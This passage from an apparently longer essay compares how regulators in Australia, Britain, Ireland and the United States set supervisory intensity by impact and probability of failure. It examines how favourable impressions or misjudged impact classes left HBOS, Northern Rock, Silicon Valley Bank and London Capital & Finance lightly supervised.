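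APRA used the index to plan its work and set priorities, and supervisors did not have to convert it into an exact number of hours. Most firms were likely to score 6 or lower, and APRA expected only a few to reach 135.

### Four stances

SOARS turned the ratings into one of four supervisory stances. Black reproduced the grid that APRA used in 2004:

| Impact | Low probability | Lower medium | Upper medium | High | Extreme |
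|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Normal | Oversight | Mandated Improvement | Restructure | Restructure |
| High | Normal | Oversight | Oversight | Mandated Improvement | Restructure |
| Medium | Normal | Normal | Oversight | Mandated Improvement | Restructure |
| Low | Normal | Normal | Oversight | Mandated Improvement | Restructure |

APRA's *Supervisory Oversight and Response System* (2017) explains what the stances involved. Firms in Normal had routine reviews and submitted data regularly. In Oversight, supervisors visited more often, asked for more detail and sometimes brought in outside experts. According to Black, some firms stayed in Oversight for years because they had chosen a risky business. A firm in Mandated Improvement had to produce and carry out a plan to fix its problems, and APRA could meanwhile require it to hold more capital or restrict its business. Restructure was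 for firms that were about to fail or posed an unacceptable risk. APRA could replace their managers, merge them with another firm or withdraw their licences.

Impact changed the supervisory stance only in the middle three columns of the grid. Even the largest bank and a tiny credit union were both in Normal, the mildest stance, if supervisors rated them unlikely to fail. APRA relied on the attention index to give the bank more of its supervisors' time.

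The grid left supervisors little room to be lenient once they had settled the ratings. One official told Black that staff now had to impose Mandated Improvement "even if they don't want to". Only APRA's board could override a stance of Mandated Improvement or Restructure. Supervisors who wanted to avoid a confrontation therefore had a reason to go back and soften the original scores, which Black calls reverse engineering.

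APRA adopted the fourth-power curve partly to counter this. The steep curve may not have helped, because it also makes small changes more rewarding. Lowering R from 3.0 to 2.8 cuts the probability index by about a quarter. APRA probably got better protection from the panel of specialists and managers that reviewed the probability rating of every high-impact and extreme-impact firm.

### Tiers and stages in APRA's current system

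In 2020, APRA began to replace PAIRS and SOARS with the Supervision Risk and Intensity (SRI) Model. APRA said the two systems had served it well, but that it had seen misconduct at a growing number of institutions and that risks such as cyberattacks had become more prominent. The new model has separate risk categories for cyber risk and for governance, culture and pay. It also lets APRA adjust scores across an industry when conditions outside the firms change. According to APRA's *Supervision Risk and Intensity (SRI) Model*, APRA uses the same model to assess every firm it regulates and set the intensity of supervision.

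The main change for the question of scrutiny is that the SRI Model keeps apart two things that the attention formula multiplied. Each firm has a tier, which depends on the damage its failure could do, and a stage, which depends on the problems supervisors have found. Six indicators determine the tier:

| Indicator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Size | How much business the firm does and how much money it holds |
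| Interconnectedness | How far its failure would spread to other institutions |
| Substitutability | How easily customers could get the same service elsewhere |
| Complexity | How hard its business and structure are to understand and take apart |
| Critical functions | Whether it provides services the economy cannot do without, such as payments |
| Resolvability | How easily the authorities could sell it or wind it down in an orderly way |

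APRA named all of these except critical functions when it announced the model. Size is the easiest to measure, but supervisors can use the other indicators to identify a small firm whose failure would do serious damage. Reviewers could adapt most of those indicators to AI systems.

Firms in Tiers 1 and 2 get the broadest and deepest risk assessments, and those in Tier 4 get simpler ones. Supervisors then use the assessment to place each firm in one of five stages. Stage 1 is routine supervision, and supervision becomes more intense at each later stage.

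The SRI calculation also stops strong ratings from diluting a bad one. With a simple average, a firm that scores 1 on nine equally weighted items and 4 on a tenth gets only 1.3, which almost hides the one item that might cause the firm to fail.

APRA had worried about this since the early days of PAIRS, when, according to Black, it used fourth-power averaging. This method raises each score to the fourth power, averages the results and takes the fourth root, which gives about 2.3 for the same ten scores. With an impact index of 225, the old attention formula would give this firm a score of 25 using the simple average and 77 using the fourth-power average. An official told Black that a supervisor would wrongly think a firm with 16 of 18 items rated low risk was fine.

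A firm's documents can affect its risk assessment under the SRI Model, and therefore its stage. A persuasive account of its controls might help keep it in Stage 1, but should not move it from Tier 1 to Tier 4. Documents might matter more for only one indicator, resolvability, because a firm's own crisis plans could influence how easy it looks to wind down. A Tier 1 firm in Stage 1 still gets one of the deeper assessments. How well this protects the public depends on how thorough those routine assessments are.

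These supervisory tiers are separate from the ones APRA uses to decide which banking rules apply. APRA's *Finalising a third tier in the banking framework* (2026) defines the new top tier as deposit-taking institutions with assets above $300 billion. That threshold involves no judgment about how hard a bank would be to replace or wind down.

### Britain's ARROW

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), Britain's main financial supervisor until 2013, called its system ARROW (Advanced, Risk-Responsive Operating FrameWork). In the original version, which Black describes, supervisors first assessed a firm's impact, using total assets and deposits for banks and annual turnover for firms that dealt in financial products. Only 1% of firms were rated high impact. More than 80% were rated low impact and received no individual risk assessment. The FSA sampled the returns of these low-impact firms and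 sometimes visited a few of these firms to examine a particular topic, but it made no random inspections.

Supervisors assessed the remaining firms on 45 items covering both the risks in the business and the firm's controls. To stop good scores from diluting bad ones, the computer gave each group of items the worst score of any item in it. If a supervisor answered "don't know", the group's score defaulted to medium-high, so a firm gained little by keeping its supervisors uninformed. Supervisors had to give reasons if they overrode the computer's result, but they could later change the underlying scores without leaving a record.

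The FSA also adjusted some impact ratings. It knew it would have to spend more time introducing credit unions to regulation than their size justified, so it gave them a higher impact rating, in effect treating £1 in a credit union as worth more than £1 in a bank.

Professional Adviser's *FSA explains Arrow risk framework* summarised the revised framework as impact multiplied by probability. According to the National Audit Office's *A Review Under Section 12 of the Financial Services and Markets Act* (2007), FSA supervisors rated the risks from a firm's environment and business, then its controls, then its oversight and governance, and combined these ratings into a "net probability". Documents about controls and governance could therefore lower the final rating, much as they could in PAIRS. For small firms, the FSA relied heavily on self-completed forms, which a computer checked against 24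 criteria.

A firm's size still strongly influenced how many supervisors it had. Eight people supervised HSBC, and each of the 1,000 largest firms had a dedicated supervisor. Smaller firms mostly dealt with the FSA by letter or through a call centre.

The National Audit Office asked the FSA to compare the hours it had spent on each firm with the firm's risk rating, and found a fairly strong correlation. This is good evidence that staff followed the ratings. It doesn't show whether the ratings were right, since the FSA had produced them itself, and supervisors were using this system when they formed their good impression of HBOS. Nearly 80% of supervisors thought the FSA usually identified the main risks, but only 46% thought it usually put appropriate resources into them, and another 46% said it sometimes did.

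### Ireland's PRISM and its replacement

Ireland's central bank introduced the Probability Risk and Impact SysteM (PRISM) in 2011, after the country's banking crisis. Impact alone set the basic number of supervisors for each firm. In *PRISM Explained* (2016), the bank promised to spend considerable time on the highest-impact firms "irrespective of the likelihood of failure", even if a large firm had a reputation for a strong board and good profits.

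The figures below come from that guide, except for the last column, which multiplies the number of firms by the supervisors for each.

| Impact category | Firms | Supervisors per firm | Total supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | about 20 | 2 to 4, or 8 for "ultra-high" firms | at least 40 |
| Medium-high | about 80 | 0.5 to 1 | 40 to 80 |
| Medium-low | about 370 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 37 to 74 |
| Low | about 9,000 | shared teams | not fixed per firm |

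The top 20 firms thus got at least about as much staff time as the 370 in the medium-low category. High-impact firms could expect an inspection every quarter. Medium-high firms had a full risk assessment every two to four years, and about a tenth of medium-low firms had a smaller one each year. At low-impact firms, the bank mostly reacted to problems, and it accepted that more of these firms might fail as a result.

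Impact scores came from figures in firms' regular returns, such as total assets and retail deposits. If a bank's score rose from 1,500 to 3,000 because it had bought part of another bank, the software moved it from medium-high to high impact and triggered closer supervision. Supervisors could override the software to raise a firm's category but not to lower it. The impact rating did not depend on how a firm described its controls, although a false return could have distorted it.

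Supervisors considered those accounts later, when they judged how likely the firm was to fail. They used inspections, meetings, stress tests and the firm's data to rate risks such as governance, credit and liquidity. If they rated any of these risks medium-high or high, they had to tell the firm what to do to reduce it. A poor rating therefore created extra work, but a good one didn't reduce the basic staffing and inspections. If a large bank's R had fallen from 3 to 2, PAIRS would have cut the supervisory attention it received by more than half, whereas under PRISM it would have kept its supervisors.

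Under this approach, supervisors may spend time at a well-run large firm when a badly run smaller one needs them more. The approach also depends heavily on measuring impact correctly. The Central Bank of Ireland's *PRISM Impact Review* (2020) found that size had been the main driver of the bank's ratings outside banking, although other factors generally also affected how much damage a failure would do. The bank added measures such as market share, which helps show how hard an insurer would be to replace.

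The review also removed insurers' solvency capital ratio from the impact calculation, which was supposed to exclude probability. This ratio compares an insurer's capital with the amount it must hold, so it is a better indicator of whether the insurer will fail than of what would happen if it did.

Ireland replaced PRISM in January 2025. The central bank now plans its supervision sector by sector, and adds close and continuous supervision for the firms that could do the most damage. Arthur Cox (2025), a law firm, expected most of these to be firms rated high impact under PRISM, and reported that firms rated medium-high or below would lose direct supervision. On the 2016 figures, that would include about 80 firms that each had at least half a supervisor. Impact ratings still influence how intensely a firm is supervised but are no longer the main factor, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's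 *Supervision*.

The Central Bank of Ireland's *Our Approach to Supervision* (2025) lists the factors that determine which firms the bank supervises most closely. Most concern consequence: the threat to financial stability, the possible harm to consumers and investors, and exposure to financial crime. But the bank also considers its experience with the firm and how well it thinks the firm can manage these risks. A good impression can therefore affect how closely the bank supervises a firm, which PRISM was meant to prevent.

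This probably matters little for the largest banks, whose importance would bring them under close supervision anyway. It could matter a good deal for firms near the boundary, where a poor opinion of management might bring in a firm that would not qualify on size alone, and a good opinion might keep another out. The 2025 document does not say how much weight each factor has, and it does not repeat PRISM's rule that judgment may only raise a firm's category. McCann FitzGerald's *Inside the CBI’s Updated Supervisory Framework* notes that, under the 2026 update, firms outside the closely supervised group can still get extra scrutiny for a time, for instance after a considerable change to their business model.

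## Bank failures in which good impressions lowered scrutiny

The FSA had been using ARROW to rate firms by impact and probability for several years when the financial crisis reached Britain. Northern Rock needed emergency funding from the Bank of England in September 2007, and HBOS needed it on 1 October 2008. The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) failed the same month. The FSA had classed all three banks as high impact, meaning that their failure could do serious damage, but it supervised them lightly. At HBOS, it did so partly because of a favourable report and a cooperative management.

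### HBOS and the consultants' report

Halifax and Bank of Scotland merged in 2001 to form HBOS, which was Britain's largest mortgage lender for most of the years before it failed. It also lent heavily on commercial property and relied on borrowing from financial markets as well as on customers' deposits. The fullest account of its supervision is the FCA and PRA's *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015). These regulators, which replaced the FSA, worked from the FSA's files and from interviews.

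In January 2004 the FSA warned HBOS about its rapid growth, its commercial property lending and its need for stable funding, much the same problems that later brought the bank down. An FSA director told the chief executive that the bank's controls were "not adequate and behind the industry". The FSA also raised the bank's capital requirement from 9% to 9.5% of its risk-weighted assets. At HBOS's size in late 2007, that half a percentage point would have come to roughly £1.4 billion.

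The FSA then required a review of the bank's risk management, which the accountancy firm PwC carried out. Its reviewers interviewed 63 people, sat in on committee meetings, and read policies, minutes, organisation charts and CVs. They concluded that the risk management framework was conceptually well defined and well communicated, and that the systems were generally working well.

The FSA had asked whether the framework worked in practice. According to the FCA and PRA, it would have been reasonable to expect some testing, such as checking how the bank had identified and measured a sample of specific risks. PwC did not say whether it had done any such testing, and the FSA had not specified that it should. In December 2004, reassured by PwC's findings and by the bank's progress in fixing its controls, the FSA put the capital requirement back to 9%. It told HBOS that the framework was "fit for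 purpose" and that it would rely considerably on the bank's own risk and audit staff.

Those staff were already changing. PwC had said it was too early to judge one part of the risk function because it had a new head, and in November HBOS made him redundant. On 20 December he told the supervisors that he had been dismissed because he did his job well. The next day, the FSA sent its letter expressing confidence in the risk function. KPMG investigated his allegations and did not uphold them. The FCA and PRA considered KPMG's investigation comprehensive but thought the FSA should not have accepted KPMG as the investigator, because it was the bank's auditor and his former employer.

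PwC's report also seems to have influenced HBOS's choice of risk director. The bank had used a headhunter to look for an outside candidate, but once it was clear that the FSA had accepted PwC's findings, the bank chose a cheaper internal candidate who was not a risk specialist. Another senior risk officer, who had wanted the job, warned supervisors in March 2005 that "proactive risk management was not an HBOS thing", and left soon afterwards. The supervisors noted that disappointment might explain her tone, and they did not commission another review. The FCA and PRA think the FSA was justified in relying on PwC's report at first, but are surprised that the FSA kept relying on it after these changes.

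### The regulatory dividend

In 2006 the FSA made it policy to offer firms a "regulatory dividend", meaning less intensive supervision, if they cooperated and had effective governance and controls. Supervisors scored 34 large financial groups on their openness and the quality of their controls. HBOS was one of 14 that did well on both.

The dividend shortened HBOS's risk mitigation programme, the FSA's list of problems that the firm had to fix. In mid-2006 supervisors removed 16 of the 20 open items and added four, leaving eight. They moved the 16 to routine meetings or folded them into a broader item about new capital rules. The 16 included the way the corporate division approved and graded loans, and the controls over HBOS's overseas businesses.

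Routine meetings came with no deadlines, and progress appears to have slowed. Some problems the FSA listed in April 2008 closely resembled ones it had raised in December 2004. The directors' minutes from July 2006 record that the FSA was comfortable relying more on the bank's senior management to identify and control risks.

Measured by meetings, HBOS still got a lot of attention. The FSA held more than 400 routine meetings with it between January 2005 and its failure, against an average of 204 for comparable banks. HBOS had several separately run divisions, which explains much of the difference. But supervisors mostly listened to managers in these meetings and did little testing of their own. Managers said the corporate division would not be "chasing deals", but its lending continued to grow. John Tiner, the FSA's chief executive until July 2007, later said it would have been "quite exceptional"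 for his staff to assess individual loan files, because he thought that was the board's job.

### Better marks for governance, worse marks overall

The FSA's surviving scores begin in late 2006. They show supervisors' opinion of HBOS's management improving as the bank approached failure.

| Risk rating | October 2006 | October 2007 | April 2008 | August 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management, governance and culture | Medium High | Medium Low | Medium Low | Medium High |
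| Control functions | Medium High | Medium High | Medium Low | Medium High |
| Governance and controls combined | Medium High | Medium High | Medium Low | Medium High |
| Overall risk | Medium High | High | High | High |

Supervisors gave HBOS a combined rating of Medium Low for governance and controls less than six months before the bank needed emergency funding. The rating meant that they saw no need for further action. Yet in February 2008 the same team appears to have concluded that the bank's control failures made it "accident prone".

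Part of the improvement came from how the FSA set the scores. The October 2006 rating for management covered only some of the bank's divisions. The poor ratings for control functions reflected specific problems, such as those with financial systems in the insurance business, and improved once supervisors had closed those items. Nobody had formally assessed whether the board was effective. Supervisors relied on impressions from meetings and on the papers the bank sent them.

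The FSA's overall risk rating of HBOS moved the other way. In October 2007, just after Northern Rock's collapse, supervisors raised it to High, earlier than for comparable banks, because HBOS depended so much on market funding. They began to monitor its cash position weekly and later daily. In April 2008 they also raised their rating of its credit risk. The FSA therefore watched HBOS closely in its last year despite having a good impression of its management.

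It probably affected what the FSA looked for. Supervisors concentrated on funding, and specialists did not discover critical weaknesses in the controls over corporate lending until July 2008. By then there was little anyone could do about the loans. From February to September 2008 the authorities considered having HBOS take over Bradford & Bingley, a weaker mortgage bank. The FCA and PRA take this as a sign that the FSA saw HBOS's problem purely as a shortage of cash, not of capital or sound loans.

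### Northern Rock's missing meetings

Northern Rock was much smaller than HBOS, but the FSA rated its impact correctly, which American supervisors did not do for Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. The FSA's mistakes came later. In early 2006 an FSA panel decided that Northern Rock merited the lightest supervisory regime and lengthened the gap between full reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. Pollock (2008) reported in *FSA's many failings* that the FSA's internal auditors could not fully establish what had happened in the run-up to a formal review in February 2006 because standard practice had not been followed.

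Such panels worked from material that the supervision teams gave them, and the FSA did not require the teams to include any developed financial analysis. Moore (2008) pointed out in *The blame game* that panel members therefore could not see how much more Northern Rock depended on market funding than its competitors did.

The auditors also counted eight routine meetings between supervisors and Northern Rock from January 2005 to 9 August 2007: none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Five of the seven took place on a single day and the other two were telephone calls. Over the same part of 2007, the five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings each, about six times as many. Their greater size and complexity hardly account for that gap. Northern Rock was also the only high-impact firm without a risk mitigation programme.

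The bank's supervisors had other work and limited experience of banks. Until June 2006, a department that mainly supervised insurers was responsible for it. A team whose only other major firm was an insurance group then took over. The bank was grouped with other deposit-taking firms for supervision in February 2007. Three heads of department were responsible for it in under three years.

When the FSA announced the audit's findings in March 2008, it admitted that this supervision had been unacceptable. But its board added that it was "by no means the case" that acceptable supervision would have changed the outcome. Hector Sants, then the chief executive, said this was impossible to judge. The FSA may well have been right, although it had an obvious interest in saying so. Northern Rock depended on markets that abruptly stopped lending, and holding 43 meetings about customer complaints would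 not have kept them lending.

The auditors also concluded that Northern Rock was an extreme case and that the FSA's general approach was sound but badly applied. Within seven months HBOS and RBS had failed too, under supervision much closer to the FSA's normal practice.

### RBS and the other reasons for light supervision

RBS argued with its supervisors more often and more forcefully than HBOS did, yet the FSA did not supervise it much more closely. This suggests that good impressions were not the only reason for light supervision. In August 2007, while RBS was trying to buy the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, the FSA had the equivalent of about four and a half people supervising it, down from seven in January 2005.

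The UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) concluded in *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) that, with one exception, its staff had supervised RBS as its approach intended, but that the approach itself was at fault. The FSA gave its supervisors too few people and specialists, and the supervisors were too unwilling to challenge managers' judgments. By December 2011, the government's stake in RBS, for which it had put in £45.5 billion, was worth about £20 billion.

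Trust in documents and managers was thus one of at least four reasons the FSA supervised these banks lightly. The clearest evidence for its effect comes from HBOS in 2004. Between January and December, the FSA raised the bank's capital requirement and then lowered it. The political climate and the economy changed little in those 11 months, but PwC reported favourably and HBOS fixed some of its controls. The records don't show how much each influenced the FSA's decision to lower the requirement.

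The FSA's HBOS team was thinly staffed throughout. In January 2005 it had the equivalent of five and a half full-time people, about two of whom worked on insurance and joint ventures. The rest covered everything else, from branch sales to overseas lending. Six of the seven people on the wider team had left by June 2006, and five of the seven then on the team had left by April 2007. The FSA postponed an interim review because it lacked staff. HBOS's next full review was due in December 2006, but the FSA did not send the resulting letter until April 2008.

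Supervisors spent much of their remaining time reading the extensive internal documents that firms had to produce to show that they treated customers fairly. Most financial risk specialists were busy assessing banks' applications to use their own models under the new capital rules. The FCA and PRA judged that the work on these applications did little to strengthen HBOS or any other major bank before the crisis.

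Politicians wanted light supervision. In May 2005 the Chancellor, Gordon Brown, promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch". The FSA later disclosed that in June its chairman, Callum McCarthy, had written to the prime minister, Tony Blair, assuring him that it used only a fraction of the resources that American regulators applied to banks of similar size and importance. Some FSA officials knew that the rules on banks' cash reserves were inadequate, but senior managers did not want to go beyond international standards because they feared being accused of burdening British firms.

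The economy also made intensive supervision seem unnecessary. By the FCA and PRA's count, Britain's economy had grown for about 60 quarters in a row, and many people thought it had become permanently more stable. In March 2007 the FSA's executive committee heard that the banking sector was sound. Only one of the 61 major topics the FSA's board discussed between January 2006 and July 2007 concerned the financial soundness of banks.

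These causes reinforced one another. The regulatory dividend was partly a way to ration staff, and a long boom made managers' assurances easier to believe. Fixing only one cause might not have achieved much, since a larger team supervising HBOS under the same instructions might just have held more meetings. The FCA and PRA think supervisors could have achieved a different result only with more people, greater experience and seniority, a different strategy and active support from the FSA's leaders.

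### "Regardless of probability of failure"

The FSA responded to the Northern Rock audit with a supervisory enhancement programme. It set a minimum number of staff for each high-impact firm, a minimum number of meetings, and a maximum of two years between full reviews of large groups. A new group of specialists checked that supervisors were following procedures. In its summary of the programme, the FSA promised that high-impact firms would be a key area of focus "regardless of probability of failure".

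In *FSA Review of Northern Rock Supervision* (2008), Jayanth Varma, a finance professor who blogs about financial markets, found this puzzling and argued that supervision should depend on both impact and probability. He thought ignoring probability would make sense only if supervisors could not assess it reliably. He also thought the published summary offered little beyond hindsight, and asked why a major reform was needed if Northern Rock was as exceptional as the FSA claimed. Soon after he wrote this in March 2008, the failures of HBOS and RBS showed that Northern Rock was less exceptional than the FSA had claimed.

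How reliable the assessments would need to be depends on how strongly supervisors act on them. Suppose two banks would do equal damage by failing, but one is four times as likely to fail. If the remaining expected loss at each bank is impact × probability ÷ supervisory time, as in the explanation of APRA's square root, the total is lowest when the riskier bank gets two-thirds of the hours.

| How supervisors divide their time | Expected loss compared with an even split |
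|---|---|
| Two-thirds to the riskier bank | 10% lower |
| Two-thirds to the safer bank, by mistake | 35% higher |

A wrong ranking does more harm than a correct one prevents, so supervisors would have to rank the two banks correctly about 78% of the time to do better than they would by ignoring probability. If they knew how often they were wrong, they could shift fewer hours, so Varma is right that even a weak estimate has some value. But the FSA seems to have had little idea how reliable its ratings were. It had no data system for tracking the scores consistently until 2006.

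A minimum staffing level prevents supervisors from assigning almost nobody to a large bank because it seems well run, which is roughly what happened at Northern Rock. Supervisors can still send extra people to a bank that worries them, so the FSA's phrase is less radical than it sounds.

### Evidence chosen by failure

Investigators examined these banks because they had failed, which limits what can be learned from them. In a group of failed banks, hindsight makes every favourable rating look mistaken and every warning look wise. If HBOS had survived, the FSA's warnings to it in January 2004 might look overcautious, and the decision to lower its capital requirement might look like a sensible response to progress.

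The FSA put 14 of its 34 large groups, or 41%, in the best category for openness and controls. Even if those scores had been worthless, about 41% of later failures would still have come from that category, so finding one there is unsurprising. To learn whether the scores behind the regulatory dividend predicted anything, researchers would need to compare how often the 14 trusted groups and the other 20 got into trouble. If one of the 14 and ten of the 20 had failed, the FSA would have judged the groups rather well overall, despite being badly wrong about HBOS.

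Accounts of failures also leave out the banks that closer supervision may have saved, since nobody investigates a failure that never happened. They cannot show what closer supervision would have achieved at the banks that did fail. The FCA and PRA write that it is difficult to say precisely how a more robust approach would have affected HBOS's balance sheet. They think intervention would have had to come several years earlier to fundamentally change the course of events, although slowing the bank's lending from August 2007 could have reduced the cost.

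The investigators could read what FSA staff had written and ask them what they remembered, but they already knew that HBOS had failed, and they acknowledge using hindsight. The records of meetings with HBOS also had gaps from mid-2006 to early 2007, just after the regulatory dividend took effect, so the investigators could not tell how hard supervisors had challenged the bank in those months.

The files show that the FSA lowered a capital requirement after receiving a report that described no testing, and removed deadlines for fixing known problems because it trusted the managers responsible for them. Neither finding depends on how many other banks failed, but one bank's files cannot establish how often such trust is misplaced. Comparing the FSA's scores for the other 33 groups with what later happened to them would be far better evidence of that.

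## Failures in which the impact rating was wrong

The FSA at least knew how much damage HBOS and Northern Rock could do. A regulator that puts a firm in too low an impact class may not discover the mistake, because it then gives the firm little attention. Silicon Valley Bank outgrew its class faster than American supervisors adjusted. Britain's regulator left London Capital & Finance among tens of thousands of small firms it did not routinely examine. Boeing itself rated how dangerous a failure of the 737 MAX's new software would be.

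### Silicon Valley Bank outgrows its class

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from just over $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

The Federal Reserve sorts the American banks it supervises mainly by assets. It treats those with $10 billion to $100 billion as regional banks and gives larger ones a dedicated team, stricter rules and closer monitoring. The dividing line was $50 billion until July 2018, when the Federal Reserve doubled it to match a new law easing the rules for mid-sized banks. The change kept Silicon Valley Bank in the regional class for at least three more years.

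Supervisors spent fewer hours on SVB as it grew, until it changed class.

| Year | Assets | Hours suggested by the planning model | Hours spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | almost $70 billion | 4,870 | 7,919 |
| 2020 | over $100 billion | 3,920 | 6,872 |
| 2022 | about $210 billion | – | 24,719 |

APRA's square-root rule gives a rough benchmark. If the 7,919 hours SVB got in 2019 was right for a $70 billion bank, an equally risky bank should have had about 9,500 hours at $100 billion (7,919 × √(100/70)) and about 13,700 at $210 billion. By this measure, SVB got too few hours in 2020, when it had 6,872, but not in 2022, when it had far more than 13,700, although nobody knows whether the 2019 figure was enough.

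Using the planning model for SVB was itself a mistake about impact, because the Federal Reserve had developed it for banks with less than $10 billion in assets. The model allotted 50 hours a year, little more than 1% of the total, to liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors who wanted their money back. Most of the rest went to the risk that borrowers would not repay. Examiners exceeded the suggested hours, but they disagreed about how free they were to do so, and one called the figures "a detrimental handcuff".

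When the pandemic began, the Federal Reserve ranked Silicon Valley Bank as a low priority because technology companies had suffered less than hotels and restaurants. It cancelled five examinations of the bank.

SVB's assets first exceeded $100 billion in December 2020, but the rule used a four-quarter average, which reached that level in June 2021. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised SVB, asked for 12 more people in March 2021 but did not have a full team until August 2022. Between the change of class and August 2022, SVB's assets grew from about $161 billion to $211 billion.

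The old team's opinion of the bank also influenced the new team. In autumn 2021 the new team considered rating SVB's governance as deficient, but officials decided that they did not have enough evidence to justify this only months after their colleagues had rated the bank satisfactory. The downgrade came in August 2022.

By then, interest rates were rising, which reduced the value of the long-term bonds SVB had bought with its customers' deposits. In the third quarter of 2022, its unrealised losses equalled 110% of its capital. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023, they tried to withdraw $42 billion, and requests for another $100 billion were waiting the next day, when the state regulator closed the bank. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion.

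SVB had 31 open supervisory findings (problems that examiners had told it to fix). Comparable banks had around 10, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wrote that contagion from SVB's failure had systemic consequences "not contemplated" by the framework that matched rules to a bank's class.

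SVB's class was based largely on size, which can be a poor guide to contagion. Nearly half of the country's venture-backed technology and life sciences companies banked with SVB. Supervisors using two of APRA's indicators, how far a failure would spread and how easily customers could go elsewhere, might have noticed this while the bank was still below $100 billion in assets, though it is easier to see now than it would have been in 2019.

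### Three explanations of the SVB failure

The Federal Reserve (2023) published its own review, led by Barr, seven weeks after SVB closed. Barr put most of the blame on SVB's directors and managers, but he also blamed the higher threshold and a change in supervisory culture. Staff told reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce burdens on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Senior officials also worried that supervisors would "pull forward" the stricter rules before SVB legally had to follow them. No formal policy required this more cautious approach, so the evidence for it is mainly what staff remembered.

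RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes Barr as writing that the old, stricter requirements might not have prevented SVB's failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

The inspector general put more of the blame on how supervisors did their jobs. They assigned too few people to SVB, most with little experience of large banks. They had no plan for moving a bank between classes, because SVB was the first to do so since the stricter rules came in. After the move, examiners neglected the danger from rising interest rates. The law firm Davis Polk, which compared the two reviews, noted that the inspector general blamed the new threshold only for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion, and did not blame a change in culture at all. The firm considers the inspector general's account more independent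 than Barr's. It therefore argues that imposing similar rules on all banks above $100 billion would be a mistake.

Jeremy Newell, a former Federal Reserve lawyer, thought the examiners had been quite assertive about the wrong things. In *Testimony of Jeremy R. Newell* (2023), he sorted the 31 open findings by subject. Thirteen concerned information technology and security, six concerned liquidity, and one concerned interest rates. The seven findings on liquidity and interest rates dealt mostly with how SVB measured its risks, not with how large they were. Newell is a senior fellow at the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, though he testified in a personal capacity. He acknowledged that the Federal Reserve had released only the documents related to the failure, so outsiders could not work out how examiners had divided their time.

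The events of 2022 support Newell, although counting findings is a crude way to measure attention. The large-bank team spent three times as many hours on SVB that year as the regional team had in 2019. In June 2022, analysts at the Federal Reserve's headquarters identified SVB as having some of the highest unrealised losses on its bonds. The team still put governance and internal audit first, and scheduled an in-depth review of interest-rate risk for May 2023, two months after the bank failed. The inspector general also concluded that the team had focused too much on the bank's processes and too little on its finances.

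The late change of class still mattered, because it probably delayed the discovery of SVB's weak liquidity management. The regional team had given SVB's liquidity the top rating every year from 2017 to May 2021. The large-bank team sent SVB six findings about weak liquidity management on 2 November 2021, within months of taking over. But all six were still open when the bank failed 16 months later, so finding the weaknesses sooner might not have prevented the failure.

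The usual remedy is to begin the transition early and make it gradual. The inspector general recommended joint reviews by both teams and a timetable for assembling the new team. One official suggested bringing in large-bank specialists when a growing bank reached $75 billion in assets. SVB passed that point in 2020. If the San Francisco branch had started recruiting in mid-2020 and taken the same 17 months, it would have had a full team by the end of 2021, before interest rates began to rise.

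This takes staff time, some of which will go to banks that stop growing and never reach the threshold. Banks can also fairly object to meeting standards that do not yet legally apply to them, although supervisors could examine a bank's readiness without enforcing those standards. Davis Polk warns about a blunter remedy, removing the differences between classes. It argues that banks would have a strong incentive to grow so that they could afford to comply with the heavier rules, which would leave the country with fewer, larger banks. The incentive is real, although the firm has an interest in that conclusion because it represents banks.

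### London Capital & Finance

London Capital & Finance (LCF) sold mini-bonds, loans that small investors make directly to a company and usually can't sell on. It told investors that it lent their money to small and medium-sized businesses. When it went into administration in January 2019, more than 11,000 people had invested around £237 million, or roughly £21,000 each, according to the British government's announcement *Independent investigation into the FCA's regulation and supervision*. Their final losses may have been different.

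The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the FSA's two successors, took over about 50,000 consumer credit firms, including LCF, from another regulator in April 2014. It classed LCF as a "flexible" firm, meaning that LCF had no supervisor of its own. *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation* (2020), by the former judge Elizabeth Gloster, found that the FCA carried out no proactive supervision of flexible firms while LCF was selling its bonds.

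The FCA had authorised LCF to broker credit, which was a sideline. Its main business was selling bonds, which did not need the FCA's permission. LCF's business plan put its revenue from regulated activities in 2015 and 2016 at zero. Anyone who judged the firm by its regulated business would have seen almost no risk. But the authorisation helped LCF sell the unregulated bonds, and many investors said they would not have bought them without it.

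The FCA received plenty of warnings. One person rang at least 15 times between July 2016 and February 2018 with detailed concerns about LCF. Call handlers did not always pass on allegations of fraud, and sometimes reassured callers that the bonds were reputable because the FCA had authorised the firm. An employee who received an anonymous letter alleging fraud thought it was mainly a matter for the police. LCF repeatedly broke advertising rules, but the FCA dealt with each breach separately. In July 2018 a supervisor closed one set of allegations with a note that they concerned unregulated activities and were "within risk tolerance".

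In September 2018, FCA staff who reviewed securities listings raised concerns about LCF's business model. The FCA opened a case on 11 September, but supervisors gave it a fairly low priority, and the person responsible had a very heavy workload. The following month an intelligence officer came across LCF's name while researching another company. The FCA arrived at LCF's offices unannounced on 10 December. LCF had recently told the FCA that it was taking in £10 million to £15 million a month. At that rate, investors would have handed over another £30 million to £45 million in the three months after the case opened.

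The FCA argued that its limited resources forced it to set priorities. Gloster accepted this in general, but did not think it excused ignoring repeated allegations of fraud. Her remit did not cover the FCA's overall priorities, so her findings don't establish that it should have regularly inspected all 50,000 firms. They show how a firm can keep a low rating despite evidence against it. Supervisors had little reason to look at LCF's accounts, and without looking they could not see how large it had become.

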